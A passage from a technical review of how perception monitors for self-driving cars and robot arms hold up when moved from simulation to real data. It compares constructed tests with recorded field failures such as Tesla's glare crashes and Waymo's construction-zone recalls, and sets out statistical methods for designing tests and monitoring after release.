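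The arm is a better test of a perception monitor because it used a real colour and depth camera on 18 real mugs. With the middle controller, the error rate was 13.3%, slightly above the guaranteed 13.0%. Four errors in 30 trials is about what a true rate of 13.0% would produce, but it is also compatible with true rates from about 4% to 31%, so the result neither contradicts nor confirms the guarantee. Across all three controllers, the monitor caught 21 of 23 failures and raised eight false alarms in 67 successful runs. This is the most encouraging of these transfers, though the task was short and involved only one type of object on a table. In training, the researchers added noise to the simulated depth images and altered random pixels in the colour images, which may have helped.

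The change was much larger in *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), where recall with one camera fell from 0.94 on simulated runs to 0.29 on real ones. I-FailSense is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, and it checks whether a robot arm has followed an instruction. It monitors the task rather than a perception network, but its input also changes from rendered to real images.

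The paper interprets this drop as difficulty in recognising failures. But its datasets label a successful run as the positive case, so the low recall means the monitor rejected most successful runs. Alarm rates can be calculated from the published scores and the sizes of the test sets. Besides the full system, the table includes Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model not trained on this task.

| Monitor | Test runs | Failures caught | Correct runs rejected | Accuracy |
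|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained in simulation | Simulated | 87% | 6% | 91% |
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained in simulation | Real | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on both | Real | 78% | 46% | 66% |
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on real runs | Real | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | Simulated | 41% | 8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | Real | 90% | 52% | 69% |

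I-FailSense caught almost as large a share of failures in real runs as in simulated ones, but the share of correct runs it rejected rose from 6% to 71%. Counting only the failures caught would have made the transfer look successful.

Accuracy can also mislead. Qwen2.5-VL was about equally accurate on the simulated and real datasets, yet it raised far more alarms on the real runs. It had not been trained on the simulated runs, so part of the increase probably comes from the real recordings themselves, which have more clutter and less stable viewpoints. Retraining the final classifiers of I-FailSense on 6,000 real examples roughly halved its false alarm rate, but the rate was still 37%.

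Grislain and colleagues created the failures in their test set of real images by taking recordings of successful runs and pairing half of them with the wrong instruction, such as one naming a different object. The results therefore do not show whether the monitor would notice a robot dropping something.

Monitors that do not use cameras suggest that how well results carry over from simulation depends heavily on the signal being monitored. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on simulated joint and motion data from a humanoid robot, then set its alarm thresholds using three one-minute runs of the real robot. Combined with a simple check that each signal stays within its normal range, the monitor caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. The short calibration on the real robot corrected for its constant differences from the simulated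 one. A camera monitor might need more calibration data, because three minutes of driving show only one kind of light and weather.

*FactoryNet* (2026), a collection of data from industrial robot arms, describes a case where simulation carried over poorly to real robots. An uncalibrated simulator conveyed the order of the steps in a task well but gave no detectable fault signal on either of two real robots. The faults showed mainly in the motor current, which the simulator reproduced poorly. After that one signal was calibrated, the simulator helped detect an added payload on a real arm. The simulated faults in the collection are also easier to detect than average, because the developers discarded those that left no measurable trace.

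In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024), a predictor based only on simulation identified failures with 11% accuracy for an arm pushing a block and 36% for a small racing car. Adding a limited number of hardware runs raised these figures to 89% and 100%. The simulation errors in these systems were mainly in the dynamics. The researchers also targeted their hardware runs at conditions that were safe in simulation, where a predictor based only on simulation would miss any failures.

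### Rendered runways and translated images

The aviation monitors described so far have the same problem as those for cars, since Dario et al. and Gupta et al. tested theirs only on rendered images. LARD, a public dataset for runway detection, contains labelled frames from real landing videos as well as rendered approaches. A tester could train a detector on the rendered images and run it with a monitor on both kinds. The tester could then compare the detector's error rate, the share of errors the monitor catches and the share of correct outputs the monitor rejects on real and rendered images.

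False alarms would deserve particular attention because the image-statistics monitor already raised many on clean renderings of new runways. Real footage adds sensor noise, haze, video compression and windscreen reflections, all of which change the amount of edges or the saturation. The monitor might reject most images from the approach even if the detector still works on them. To isolate the effect of rendering, the tester would have to render the same runway from the same positions as in the video, because the real and rendered parts of a dataset can also differ in their runways, distances and weather.

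Image translation could narrow the perception gap without a physical vehicle. A generative network redraws each simulated image to look like a real photograph, as CARLA2Real does for images from the CARLA simulator. CycleGAN, a common method, doesn't need matching pairs of simulated and real images. It learns to translate in both directions, and training penalises any difference between an original image and the result of translating it there and back.

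Stocco and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 12,000 images to make simulated images of the track look real, and tested how well this translation preserves the position of the road. The simulator recorded the car's position in the lane for each image, so they trained a second network to estimate that position from the translated images. On real images, this network was off by 2.3 centimetres on average. Scaled from the width of the track to a lane 3.5 metres wide, that error would be about 16 centimetres.

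The translation therefore kept the lane's geometry largely intact, which helps keep a lane keeper's labels valid. But the test covered only ordinary images from one track, and the images had no motion blur because the researchers placed the car by hand at fixed positions. The test does not show how the translation would affect fog, glare or a strange object.

A monitor test needs those cases, but translating them can remove the signal that should trigger the alarm. A CycleGAN learns to produce images that resemble the real photographs it was trained on. If these all show clear weather, training rewards it for turning simulated fog into a clear or merely pale scene. The novelty score then falls because the fog has gone, and the perception network makes fewer errors for the same reason. A mattress in the lane might likewise become a patch of road, while the simulator's label still marks a mattress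 there. The tester would then count a miss even though the image no longer contained anything to detect.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that translation can introduce artefacts and hallucinated content. They also note that it takes extra computing time and leaves the actuation gap unchanged. If the generator draws a false lane line and the perception network follows it, a monitor is right to raise an alarm, but an alarm over a faint texture that the network ignores is false.

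A tester can check for these effects by translating ordinary simulated frames as well as foggy ones, then comparing the monitor's alarm rates on real ordinary frames, translated ordinary frames and translated foggy frames. Suppose these rates are 5%, 25% and 40%. The rise from 5% to 25% comes from rendering and translation, because neither set of frames contains fog. Only the rise from 25% to 40% could be a response to fog. The tester can also check whether translation has weakened the fog by measuring the contrast of lane markings at several distances before and after translation. If a marking 50 metres ahead has 22% of its clear-weather contrast in the simulated image but 60% in the translated one, the monitor is being tested in thinner fog than the tester specified.

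## How recorded field failures compare with the constructed tests

Crash investigations, recall filings and recorded drives show how perception fails on public roads, in conditions that no tester chose. These records are few and often incomplete, but some describe a failure in enough detail to check whether a corruption suite, a simulator or an outlier generator would have included it. The most detailed record concerns a perception monitor in about 3.2 million cars.

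### Tesla's camera monitor in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when something impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver. This software is a perception monitor for covariate shift. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls it a degradation detection system.

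NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that precedes any forced recall. Its opening summary for that stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six later incidents that may be related. The latest public step appears to be a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. No recall appears to have followed.

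The documents contain findings about particular crashes and a suspicion about the whole fleet. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, a perception error that the monitor missed or flagged too late.

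NHTSA is concerned that the monitor, in both its original and updated forms, generally fails to detect glare and airborne obscurants or to warn of them properly. The agency has not established that the cars are defective, and its July letter still uses the term "alleged defect". Its summary doesn't give the number of the nine crashes in which the monitor gave no warning, or the number in which it warned too late. A lower threshold might fix late warnings, but it would not help if the monitor's score hardly responds to glare.

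Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is the closest thing in the public record to running a new monitor on old field failures. "Might have affected" is weaker than "would have caught", so three is an upper limit on the number the update would have caught. The nine crashes are all ones that the original monitor failed to prevent, so the result doesn't measure the updated monitor's overall catch rate. Even if a later version caught all nine, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 28%.

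### What a suite or a simulator would have contained

The July letter links the known crashes to fog, glare and airborne dust. The standard corruption suite has a function for fog but none for dust, and its brightness function is a poor substitute for glare. NHTSA counts a condition as reduced visibility only if the car cannot clear it, and mentions exposure compensation as a way to handle light shining into the camera. The brightness function bypasses exposure compensation, which determines whether a low sun blinds the camera.

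Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated system, and it has asked in a letter for the tests behind the claim. If the technique works on raw sensor data, as its name suggests, a test that alters finished images could not measure its benefit.

A simulator comes closer to field conditions because testers can drive the car from shade into low sun. But the rendered image must also reproduce how a dirty windscreen scatters light and how the sensor saturates, and an error in either could change the monitor's score.

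Timing is a bigger difference between these crashes and a set of still images. NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises reduced visibility
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
- from detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

None of these can be measured on single images. A warning just before impact would count as correct in a test that scores every frame separately, but as a miss in SelfOracle's test.

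A driver may miss even a timely alarm. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. A test of the monitor's decisions would not detect the changes to the alert, although both could affect whether a driver takes over.

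The fatal crash combined the glare with an unusual situation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that a Tesla with FSD engaged struck a 71-year-old woman at high speed on an Arizona highway in November 2023, after she had got out of her car to help direct traffic following an earlier accident. People are a familiar class, but they rarely stand on highways. Tests that brighten ordinary street scenes or place people on the road in clear weather each reproduce only one of these conditions. A tester would have to combine them to find out whether the monitor still warns.

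### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's driverless robotaxis entered freeway construction zones 13 times on three days in spring 2026, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane.

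The Phoenix events point to a perception failure. In the Bay Area events, according to the filing, the software may have given priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning failure, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which without the cars' logs, so it would be wrong to count all seven events as misses by a perception monitor.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone.

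But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar events between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Wilkins quotes an official description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and the car's response to it.

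Days after California barred robotaxis from its freeways, Waymo issued two new recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, and puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

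The spring filing mentions no fog, glare or other sensor impairment, so a corruption suite would not have contained these failures. Generated outliers would not have helped much either. The rendered dataset SDAC includes traffic cones, but only a few at a time, whereas a lane closure is marked by a row of cones whose meaning depends on their arrangement. If cones are a known class, a monitor for strange objects should accept each one, so it could work correctly and still give no warning as the car drives between them.

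A simulator could reproduce such a closure, but someone would have to think of varying the spacing of the cones, knocking some over, and placing signs where real road crews do. The 13 spring events give only limited guidance, because seven happened on one day in one region and five on another day in Phoenix. If each day's events count as one independent failure, a monitor that caught all 13 could still have a miss rate of up to 63%.

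### Incidents in which perception worked

In another Waymo filing, the failure was in planning, not perception. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the robotaxi had detected the water correctly, an alarm from a perception monitor would have been false.

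Planning was probably also at fault in a December 2025 recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus, then drove on before the bus switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, though the software may have misread the state of its lights. The construction and flood filings do not mention errors in predicting what other road users will do.

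Sometimes the component that failed in a crash is unknown. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports three deaths and 11 injuries. The software may have failed to detect the vehicles, or it may have detected them and not braked. Until investigators establish which, the crashes should not count as evidence for or against a perception monitor.

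### Failures in seemingly normal situations

Crash records overrepresent failures with dramatic consequences. In the dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Bogdoll (2025) instead looked for failures in recorded driving data by comparing two models that learned the same task in different ways. When the models disagree about a scene, at least one must be wrong, so the search needs no human labels. One of the dissertation's contributing papers applies this method to lidar point clouds.

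On real-world data, the comparison revealed whole categories of model failure, "most often in seemingly normal situations". This is a problem for a monitor that responds only to unusual input. Let u be the share of perception errors that occur on unusual inputs, β the monitor's alarm rate on unusual inputs and α its alarm rate on ordinary ones. If its alarms have nothing to do with errors within either group, then

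share of errors caught = u·β + (1 − u)·α

With β = 95% and α = 5%, the result depends almost entirely on u:

| Share of errors on unusual inputs (u) | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| 100%, as in a test that counts only errors on corrupted images | 95% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% |

The assumption about ordinary inputs is realistic for some monitors. In the runway study, for example, the image-statistics monitor did about as well as random alarms on unaltered images.

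Bogdoll's finding is consistent with fog and glare making errors more likely. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most errors can occur there even if a foggy frame is far more likely to contain an error than an ordinary one.

The search method may also favour ordinary scenes, because it relies on two models disagreeing. If both miss a car in dense fog, the comparison does not reveal the failure. A scene that looks normal to a person may still produce unusual features inside the network, which a feature-based monitor could detect, so the finding counts most heavily against monitors that check only the image.

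The constructed test closest to the recorded field failures is by Grewal and colleagues, who had deliberately faulty networks steer a simulated car in sunshine. This was the condition in which SelfOracle did worst. But a fault that researchers build into a network may be easier to detect than one that remains after a manufacturer's own testing.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases that have enough detail for a comparison. A construction zone is hard to classify as either covariate or semantic shift, because the objects are familiar and only their arrangement is unusual.

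| Case | What failed | Visible cause | Type of shift | Nearest constructed test | What that test lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, glare | Perception and its monitor | Bright light into the camera | Covariate | Suite's brightness function, or low sun in a simulator | Exposure control in the suite, and a real lens and sensor in both |
| Tesla, fog and dust | Perception and its monitor | Particles in the air | Covariate | Suite's fog, or fog in a simulator | Contrast loss that grows with distance in the suite, and dust in both |
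| Waymo, Phoenix | Probably perception | Signs closing a ramp | Familiar objects, unusual arrangement | Rendered street scenes with cones | Signs that close a road |
| Waymo, Bay Area | Perception, planning or both | Cones closing a lane | Familiar objects, unusual arrangement | Rendered street scenes with cones | A full row of cones, and the other hazards the car was avoiding |
| Waymo, flood | Planning | Water across the road | Semantic | Puddles in a simulator | Water too deep to cross |
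| KIT, recorded drives | Perception | Often none | Often none apparent | Faulty networks in simulated sunshine | Faults that arise in ordinary training |

None of these failures involves an object of an unknown kind, such as the sofas and cows that researchers paste into street scenes. A team could therefore do well on generated outliers without testing for any of the perception failures in the table. Six cases are far too few to show that such objects are harmless, though, and a car that hits debris without injuring anyone may never appear in a public investigation.

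### What the public record leaves out

The nine Tesla crashes cannot give a catch rate, because when a monitor warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. Even if every missed warning in glare ended in a crash, nine crashes could come from 900 dangerous episodes of which the monitor caught 99%, or from ten of which it caught one.

Even the crash records may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Companies can also keep details from the public. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redacted federal records limit what outsiders can learn.

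Monitor scores are rarely public. In the July letter, Tesla is asked for the numbers a tester would need, including true and false positives and negatives for two versions of its visibility monitor, their thresholds, and how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. Tesla may request confidential treatment for its answers.

The number of uneventful miles in the same conditions is also unknown. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not show how far the cars drove in glare without a crash, or how often the monitor raised a false alarm there. The Waymo recall reports similarly omit how many construction zones the cars passed correctly.

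No public study seems to score the same monitor on both a constructed suite and recorded field failures. Keser and colleagues tested monitors in artificial and real weather, but they counted how many bad-weather images the monitors detected, not how many failures. Yang and colleagues measured how often a dashboard symbol flagged poor lane markings on real roads, but had no matching constructed test. The correlation studies mostly concern the accuracy of perception networks, not monitors. If Tesla answers the July letter in full, NHTSA will have both the monitor's validation results and the logs of crashes the monitor did not prevent, and could make part of this comparison.

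## Designing a test that supports a claim about the field

Until someone publishes such a comparison, a team has to establish how constructed tests relate to field failures for its own vehicle. It should settle most of the design before running any tests, because it is hard to choose a fair definition of an error after seeing which definition favours the monitor.

### From the claim to a list of shifts

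The first step is to write down the claim. The maker of a lane keeper might claim that, on motorways in fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 metres, the monitor catches at least 80% of lane errors larger than 30 centimetres, with at most one false alarm per 100 hours. The 80% is a claim about a level, and supporting it requires runs in real fog. The false alarm limit is a claim about a threshold, and supporting it requires many hours of uneventful driving. To claim only that this monitor beats another, the team can compare the two on the same real recordings. Teams that skip this step tend to substitute one claim for another, for instance by presenting a high AUROC as if it were a catch rate at the threshold used in the car.

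Next, the team lists what could make the network fail, working from the operational design domain and known field failures. Starting from the 15 corruptions in the standard suite is easier, but those include elastic stretching and leave out glare and dust. The list should also include errors with no visible cause, since recorded drives contain many of them.

For each cause, the team then picks a constructed shift and records what the shift omits:

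| Expected cause | Constructed shift | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Simulated fog that thickens with distance | Moisture on the windscreen, scattered headlights |
| Low sun | Simulated drive out of shade into low sun | Dirt on the glass, the real camera's exposure control |
| Roadworks | Rendered cones and temporary lines | Layouts that nobody thought of |
| Mattress in the lane | Object inpainted into road photographs | The approach over time, true shadows |
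| No visible cause | None | Everything, so only recorded drives can test it |

The last column shows where the team most needs real data. If they leave it empty, they will soon generalise a good result in simulated fog to all fog, including fog that condenses on the windscreen.

### Tuning, labels and false alarms

Developers need some constructed shifts to tune a monitor, but they should keep whole types of shift out of tuning, not just individual corruptions. Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers lost under their 40 corruptions. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category, such as blurs, and 0.10 for corruptions in different categories. A team that tunes on one kind of blur and tests on another is therefore testing on a shift much like the one it tuned on. These correlations are for classifier accuracy, and the gap may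 be larger or smaller for monitors.

Each frame should be labelled by whether the network's output was wrong by more than the tolerance in the claim, here 30 centimetres. Labelling every foggy frame as one that needs an alarm is easier, but it rewards a monitor that rejects everything in fog. Labels based on crashes would also count planning errors. If the test uses pasted or generated objects, it should also include familiar objects added in the same way, to check whether the monitor is reacting to the editing.

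Testers should measure the false alarm rate on real drives in which the network worked, whatever the weather, including drives through light fog that the car copes with. Such drives are plentiful. Scores can also shift between the simulator and the car, as the uncertainty of the model car's networks did, so a threshold set in simulation may produce far more alarms on the road.

The team should also count alarm episodes per hour, not just the share of frames with a false alarm. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 108 alarm frames an hour, which could be one alarm lasting 3.6 seconds or 108 separate flickers. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours, the team needs about 300 hours without one, provided that false alarms occur independently. Some alarms on these drives will be correct, because small perception errors often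 pass unnoticed. Counting every alarm as false therefore slightly overestimates the false alarm rate, which is acceptable for an upper limit.

### Weighting the conditions

The report should give results within each condition before any average, because the mix of clean and altered frames can by itself raise or lower the AUROC. If the claim covers all driving, the team has to weight the conditions by how often it expects them to occur, which it can estimate from weather records and fleet logs.

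Weighting goes wrong easily, because the share of errors caught has a different denominator from the share of frames. Take a monitor with these hypothetical results:

| Condition | Share of frames | Network error rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Low sun | 4% | 3% | 60% |
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The monitor catches 58% of the network's errors on the road. In 100,000 frames, the network makes 190 errors in clear weather, 120 in low sun and 100 in fog, and the monitor catches 76, 72 and 90 of them, or 238 of 410. Neither the plain average of the last column (63%) nor the average weighted by share of frames (41%) gives this figure. Safety gain and residual hazard are easier to combine because they are shares of all inputs, so they can be averaged using the frame shares as weights.

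The frequencies are uncertain, so the team should repeat the calculation with other plausible values. If fog makes up 2% of frames instead of 1%, and clear weather makes up one percentage point less, the share caught rises to 64% even though the monitor has not changed.

### Two purposes for real runs

A team can use small real-world tests to estimate a rate or to search for unexpected failures, but these need different runs. The team picks scenarios at random to estimate a rate, and picks the scenarios it knows least about to search for failures.

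Parashar and colleagues devised a way to search for a robot's failures when its simulator is poor. They first find the conditions in which the simulated robot fails and set these aside. They then spread the first real runs over the remaining conditions, which are safe in simulation, and use the results to train a model that predicts risk. Each later run tests a condition that the model still predicts to be safe, as far as possible from those already tested, and the result is used to update the model. Each of these later runs therefore either confirms a safe region or finds a failure that the simulator missed.

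Failures found this way belong in the next version of the test, but their frequency is not an estimate of how often they occur on the road. If a team counts them together with failures from the random runs, the resulting failure rate will depend on how hard the team searched.

A modest number of real runs can be enough to rank two monitors, because both can watch the same drive and only the runs on which they disagree affect the ranking. Suppose monitor A catches 12 failures that B misses, and B catches 3 that A misses. If both were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The team can choose A without knowing either monitor's catch rate precisely.

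### Correcting a simulated estimate with paired runs

A level is harder to establish, and here simulation can stretch a small real test. A paired run is the same scenario executed once in simulation and once in reality. The pairs show how far the simulator is off on average, and the tester adds this difference to the result of a much larger set of simulated runs:

corrected rate = mean of all simulated runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the pairs

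*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction to estimate how well robot arms handle objects. The correction comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few true measurements. It works even if the simulator is biased, because it uses the pairs of simulated and real results to measure the bias and remove it.

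Suppose the team simulates 10,000 drives into fog. The network makes a lane error in each, and the monitor misses 10% of these errors. The team then repeats 100 other scenarios both in simulation and on a test track, with this result:

| | Missed in reality | Caught in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in simulation | 9 | 2 |
| Caught in simulation | 9 | 80 |

In these 100 scenarios, the monitor misses 18 errors in reality and 11 in simulation, a difference of 7 percentage points. Adding this difference to the overall simulated miss rate of 10% gives a corrected miss rate of 17%. This is slightly below the 18% from the real runs because these scenarios were a little harder than average, with a simulated miss rate of 11% rather than 10%.

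To find the standard error, score each pair as real minus simulated. Nine pairs score +1, two score −1 and 89 score 0. The variance of these scores is 0.11 − 0.07² ≈ 0.105, so

standard error = √(0.105/100 + 0.09/10,000) ≈ 0.033

where 0.09 is the variance of the simulated results, 0.1 × 0.9. The corrected miss rate is therefore 17% with a standard error of about 3.3 points. The real runs alone give 18% with a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82/100), or 3.8 points. About 139 real runs would be as precise as the corrected estimate, so the simulation is worth about 39 extra real runs.

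More simulated runs would hardly reduce the standard error, because the second term under the root is already less than 1% of the first. Even a million runs would leave the standard error at 3.2 points.

The result does not yet support the claim that the monitor catches at least 80% of errors. The estimate is 83%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 78%. If the rates stayed the same, the team would need about 325 pairs to raise the bound to 80%.

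This example is simpler than most tests because every run contains a lane error both in simulation and on the road. Often the network will fail in only one of the two. The team can then correct two rates separately, the share of all runs with a missed error and the share with any error, and divide the first by the second. If the corrected rates are 3.4% and 20%, the miss rate is again 17%. Dropping the scenarios in which the network made no error in simulation would be a mistake, because the network fails in some of them on the road and the monitor may miss exactly those failures.

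### How the gain depends on agreement

The correction helps only if simulation and reality tend to agree on individual runs. In each row of the next table, the monitor misses 18 of 100 errors in reality and 11 in simulation, so the corrected rate is always 17%. The rows differ only in how many errors the monitor misses in both.

| Missed in both | Only in reality | Only in simulation | Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent real runs | Equivalent real runs, best weight |
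|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.6 points | 224 | 226 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.58 | 3.3 points | 139 | 151 |
| 7 | 11 | 4 | 0.42 | 3.8 points | 101 | 121 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 0.25 | 4.3 points | 79 | 107 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 0.00 | 5.0 points | 60 | 100 |

If the real and simulated runs have seven misses in common, the simulation barely improves the estimate. With fewer shared misses, the correction makes the estimate worse than using the real runs alone, because it adds the simulator's noise to the noise in the real runs.

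The last column shows a remedy described by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*. They multiply the simulated results by a weight that shrinks as the correlation falls. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)) · Var(real)/n

where ρ is the correlation within pairs, n the number of pairs and N the number of simulated runs without a real partner. In the example, the best weight is 0.71 and the estimate becomes 17.3%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. A simulator that carries no information then costs nothing except the effort of building it.

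However, the weight has to be estimated from the data, and with few pairs the resulting interval can be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues object to this method for that reason. In their tests, a smaller share of such intervals contained the true value as they added simulations. Their own intervals are valid for any number of pairs. The simple standard error can also be too small when disagreements are rare. If all 100 pairs agreed, it would fall to 0.3 points, but the true share of disagreeing pairs could still be as high as 3%.

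Experiments with real robots show smaller gains than the formula allows. Badithela and colleagues tested two controllers for a robot arm with 60 pairs each. With correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% and over 20%, respectively. When they left out the one difficult starting position for the second controller, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulation results distinguished the difficult position from the easy ones but did not predict which trials from the easy positions would fail.

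The same could happen to a monitor test. A simulator may correctly show that dense fog is harder than light fog, which produces a good correlation across both, but fail to predict which errors the monitor will miss within dense fog. The gain for a claim about all fog is then a poor guide to the gain for dense fog alone, so the team should calculate the correlation separately for each condition in its claim.

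Testers can improve the agreement between simulated and real results without extra real runs. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and in the real runs, and averaged 20 simulated runs from positions close to the real one to reduce the effect of chance in any single run. Luo and colleagues trained a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene. This can raise the correlation considerably, but pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate, so testers lose those pairs unless they train on data from elsewhere.

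### Which runs to pair

For the correction to hold, Badithela and colleagues assume that the tester draws all scenarios independently from the conditions of interest, then picks at random which ones to repeat in reality. Both requirements are hard to meet when testing a vehicle.

Random picking fails if the team avoids dangerous scenarios. Suppose half the simulated drives are in light fog, where the real miss rate is 2 points above the simulated one, and half are in dense fog, where it is 12 points above. The right correction is 7 points. A team that finds dense fog too risky for its test track would add only 2 points to the simulated rate of 10% and report a miss rate of 12% instead of 17%. The standard error would not reflect this bias. The team could instead draw pairs at random within each kind of fog and weight the two differences by how common each kind is, or restrict its claim to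 light fog.

Pairs are not independent if many of them share a cause. If a hundred drives took place on five foggy mornings, the team should treat each morning as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

The additional simulated scenarios must also come from the same distribution as the pairs. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the additional simulated objects from separate 3D libraries, filtered for similar types. Their guarantee for the real objects therefore depends on how closely the library objects match them.

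Vehicle makers can obtain pairs from ordinary drives by replaying recorded sensor logs in simulation, a method Luo and colleagues describe. If the real drives are a random sample of the fleet's driving, the pairs are too. For a corruption suite, the tester could add artificial fog to ACDC's clear images and pair each one with its matched image taken in real fog.

### Checking the claim after release

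A claim that was true at release can become false when the fleet moves to a new region or the cameras age. To check it, somebody has to label data after the drive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed, using the same kind of correction as in paired runs. At each time step, a second model labels a batch of new inputs, and its error is measured against a few true labels.

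The method tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U_0 + ε

L_t is a lower confidence bound on the running risk at time t, U_0 is an upper bound on the error rate under the original conditions, and ε is the increase that the operator tolerates. The bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use stays limited even if the operator checks the result after every step. The experiments used a limit of 25%, which is high for a fleet, but a stricter limit would delay the alarm.

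Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of small photographs while gradually increasing the Gaussian noise. Each step added one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the method raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, and a method without labels raised none in the period tested. Using the unlabelled images shortened the delay from about 200 steps to about 160. If a carmaker labelled one frame a day, a delay of 160 steps would last more than five months.

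Artificial noise on small photographs is a constructed shift, so the delay may be quite different on the road. The limit on false alarms transfers more easily because it does not depend on the kind of shift or the quality of the second model, but it does require the labelled inputs to be a random sample of what the system sees at each step.

A test of a perception monitor would track the share of frames in which the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. These missed errors never appear among the frames that triggered an alarm, which are the ones engineers naturally look at, so the labelled sample must include frames without alarms. If one frame in 1,000 contains a missed error, labelling 1,000 random frames will find about one, so a small fleet will learn little about rare failures this way.

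The running average also reacts slowly after a long period of low error. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach a limit of 10%, even if every frame has a label. Restarting the calculation with each software version or season avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

A less demanding check uses only the monitor's scores. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) compare each new score with a fixed sample of old ones and record its rank. If nothing has changed, the probability of every possible next rank is known exactly. The method places imaginary bets against these probabilities, and its stake grows only if the ranks keep deviating from them consistently. It raises an alarm when the stake has grown a hundredfold, which has at most a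 1% chance of happening if nothing has changed.

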